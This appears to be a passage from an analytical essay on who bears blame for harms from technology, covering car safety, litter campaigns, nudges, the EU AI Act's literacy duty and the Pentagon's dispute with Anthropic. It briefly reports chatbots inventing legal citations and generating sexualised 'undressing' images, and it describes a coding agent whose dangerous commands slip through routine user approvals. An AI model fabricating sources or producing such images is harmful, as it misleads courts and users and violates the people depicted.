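Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software fault. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and by the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had already traced them to the manufacturer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely to form soon after a highly publicised accident. This may explain why Carro and Lagnado found little sign of one. Brown's ratings fell even when he had left the AI unattended, but the participants were reading the results of a finished investigation that had found the developer negligent.

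Steven Schwartz, who filed citations that ChatGPT had invented, was not in a moral crumple zone, because he could have looked up the cases in minutes. The term fits better when a company adds a human check that can't work. Suppose a programming agent asks its user to approve 300 commands a day, and one in 10,000 would do serious damage. The user will see a dangerous command about once every 33 days, among thousands of harmless ones, and will probably approve it. The company can then say the user agreed. If the agent asked only before deleting data or sending money, the user would have a real chance to stop it, and it would be fairer to blame someone who approved the command without reading it.

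### Careless drivers and litterbugs

Manufacturers blamed users for harm long before AI. For decades, American carmakers and road-safety groups taught that the main cause of crashes was "the nut behind the wheel", a joking term for a bad driver. They recommended driver education, safety slogans and stricter policing. They were partly right, because drivers did cause most crashes.

The lawyer Ralph Nader argued in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) that a crash involves two collisions. The car hits something, and then the people inside hit the car. Whoever caused the first collision, engineers could make the second less deadly with seat belts, padded dashboards and steering columns that collapse on impact. General Motors had detectives investigate Nader's private life, and its president apologised to a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. Later that year, Congress gave the federal government power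 to set safety standards for cars. In 1968, the court in *Larsen* accepted much the same reasoning as Nader.

About 5.5 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 1966, compared with about 1.3 in 2023. Better roads, better medicine and campaigns against drunk driving contributed to the decline, so car design explains only part of it. Nader was also wrong about some things. A government-commissioned study in 1972 found that the Chevrolet Corvair, the car he criticised most, handled no worse than its competitors.

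Seat belts protect people only if carmakers fit them and people wear them. New cars had to have belts from 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one American in seven wore one. Use rose after states began to require it in 1984, and it is now about 90%. People who blamed "the nut behind the wheel" were wrong to treat drivers' faults as a reason not to change the car's design.

Litter campaigns followed a similar pattern. In 1953, Vermont banned throwaway beer bottles, and packaging and drinks companies helped found Keep America Beautiful, which urged the public to stop littering. Its most famous advertisement, from 1971, showed an actor dressed as a Native American shedding a tear over rubbish, with the slogan "People start pollution. People can stop it." That year, Oregon passed a law requiring refundable deposits on beer and soft-drink containers. Many of the companies behind the campaign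 opposed such laws.

People do litter, just as the users Musk threatened with consequences did ask Grok for the pictures. But a bottle deposit reduces litter even when someone ignores every anti-litter advertisement, because somebody else will pick up the bottle for the money.

### Individual and systemic remedies

The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein spent about two decades looking for ways to help individuals save more, eat better and use less energy, and they now think much of this work was a mistake. *The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023) distinguishes *i-frame* policies, which help individuals cope with a system, from *s-frame* policies, which change the system's rules. A letter telling households how much electricity their neighbours use is an i-frame policy, and a carbon tax is an s-frame policy.

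Their first complaint is that individual remedies achieve little. They cite an analysis of 126 trials run by two American government "nudge units", covering 23 million people. The average effect was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in academic journals, which tend to publish trials that succeeded.

They also argue that weak remedies reduce support for stronger ones. In experiments that Loewenstein ran with David Hagmann and Emily Ho, people who heard about a plan to enroll households automatically in green electricity became less willing to support a carbon tax. Support for the tax increased when people learned how little the plan would achieve. Other evidence is weaker. A meta-analysis found that adopting one environmentally friendly habit slightly reduces people's support for environmental policies, while another review found mixed results.

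Chater and Loewenstein accuse corporations of promoting individual remedies because these don't threaten their business. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, co-author of *Nudge*, called this a "conspiracy theory". Chater and Loewenstein reply in *Where next for behavioral public policy?* (2023) that companies don't need to conspire, because each can lobby for its own interests without coordinating. This reply is fair, but it doesn't show that any particular campaign was meant to prevent regulation, which historians have to establish case by case.

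Johnson and Dana agree that companies often shape the rules to suit themselves, but warn that a bad nudge only wastes resources, while "poor regulation can lay waste to us all". Their warning is relevant to AI because inspectors are still working out how to test models. Chater and Loewenstein agree that caution is necessary, but think powerful interests often write the worst regulations.

### Article 4 and AI literacy

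Among remedies that focus on individuals, governments most favour *AI literacy*, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to teach it since February 2025. The original text, which the data-protection consultancy DATUREX reproduces, required AI makers and organisations that use AI to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of literacy among their staff.

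In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is a compromise that took effect in July. Companies must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The preamble says that a strict duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones. The learning platform AI Campus welcomed the result in *EU AI Act* (2026) because training remains compulsory.

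The duty in Article 4 covers employees and others who operate AI on a company's behalf. A law firm has to train its lawyers, but nobody has to train the people who most need help, such as a patient who asks a chatbot about a headache or a person who goes to court without a lawyer. A firm would probably have complied even if its lawyers took a good course and then filed invented citations.

The same regulation introduced the ban on undressing tools, which sets a much stricter standard than the rule on staff training. Employers have to make an effort to train their staff, but makers' safeguards must "reliably prevent" these images. That is sensible, because a maker can test a filter and improve it, whereas an employer can't control what an employee remembers.

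The European regulation gives makers of high-risk AI built into products an extra year, until August 2028, before their main duties apply. Some of these makers also got a looser training duty, so Europe is not simply moving responsibility from users to makers.

### Does training reduce harm?

Evidence that AI literacy training prevents harm is weak. The Australian trial of an animation about ChatGPT measured only people's intentions. Sullivan & Cromwell required its lawyers to take AI training and still filed fabricated citations. That failure doesn't show that the training was useless, because nobody knows how many errors it prevented. Shi and colleagues found no clear link between how well people thought they understood AI and how well they spotted manipulation, but their sample of 34 people was too small to rule out a link.

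Research on other subjects suggests that education can change behaviour, though sometimes only slightly. Kristal and Davidai, two of Chater and Loewenstein's commentators, go too far in saying that targeted education almost never does. A review of 76 randomised experiments found that financial education improves how people handle money as well as what they know about it. But a large trial of training against phishing emails supports their scepticism. Over eight months, researchers sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,000 employees of a San Diego hospital system, and those who had received training had an average failure rate only 1.7% lower than those who had not.

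Training probably works best when it teaches one easy action at the moment someone needs it. For example, a lawyer taught to "look up every citation before you file" can do so with a free tool. Advice to "be critical of what chatbots tell you" doesn't help people tell which answers are wrong, so someone who followed it strictly would distrust the good answers too.

AI companies are paying for some of this education. In July 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to put $23 million into an academy that teaches American schoolteachers to use AI. Teachers asked for the help and the companies gain future customers, so the programme may not be meant to distract from regulation, but it could still weaken support for it. Researchers could test this by telling half the participants in a study about an AI literacy programme, then asking all of them whether AI makers should have to meet safety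 standards. If those told about the programme were less supportive, Chater and Loewenstein's worry would apply to AI as well.

### How positions change with interests

In most cases so far, the company has blamed users, while its critics have blamed the product. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic reversed these roles. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

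A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

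The government was in effect arguing that the user should decide how to use the tool, which is close to Andrew Ng's view when he opposed SB 1047. But Ng wanted the law to punish harmful uses, and that protects people less when the user is the government that enforces the law. A maker's contract may then be one of the few limits left. Still, voters can remove a government but not the managers of an AI company, so it is also reasonable to object to letting a company decide what an army may do.

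The Pentagon treated a developer's control over its closed model as a threat because the developer could cut off the military's access, just as it could a criminal's.

Makers also cite misuse to deny liability in court, as OpenAI has done in the Raine case, and to explain why they keep their models closed. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared malicious uses, then released it that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. When it launched GPT-4 in 2023, it gave no details of the model's size or construction, citing both safety and "the competitive landscape". Secrecy served both aims, so outsiders couldn't tell how much each had mattered.

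In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models would be safer than closed ones. A year later, as Meta spent heavily to catch up with its rivals, he wrote that it would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The change may have been sincere as well as convenient, because Meta's models had become more capable by then.

Misuse can be both a good reason to keep a model closed and a good defence in a particular lawsuit, but a company that gives the reason will find the defence harder to sustain. It has said that it expects misuse, and by keeping control of the model it has kept the means to prevent some of it. The company could still say in court that it expected terrorists and not a suicidal teenager, but it would then have to explain why it had planned for the rarer case.
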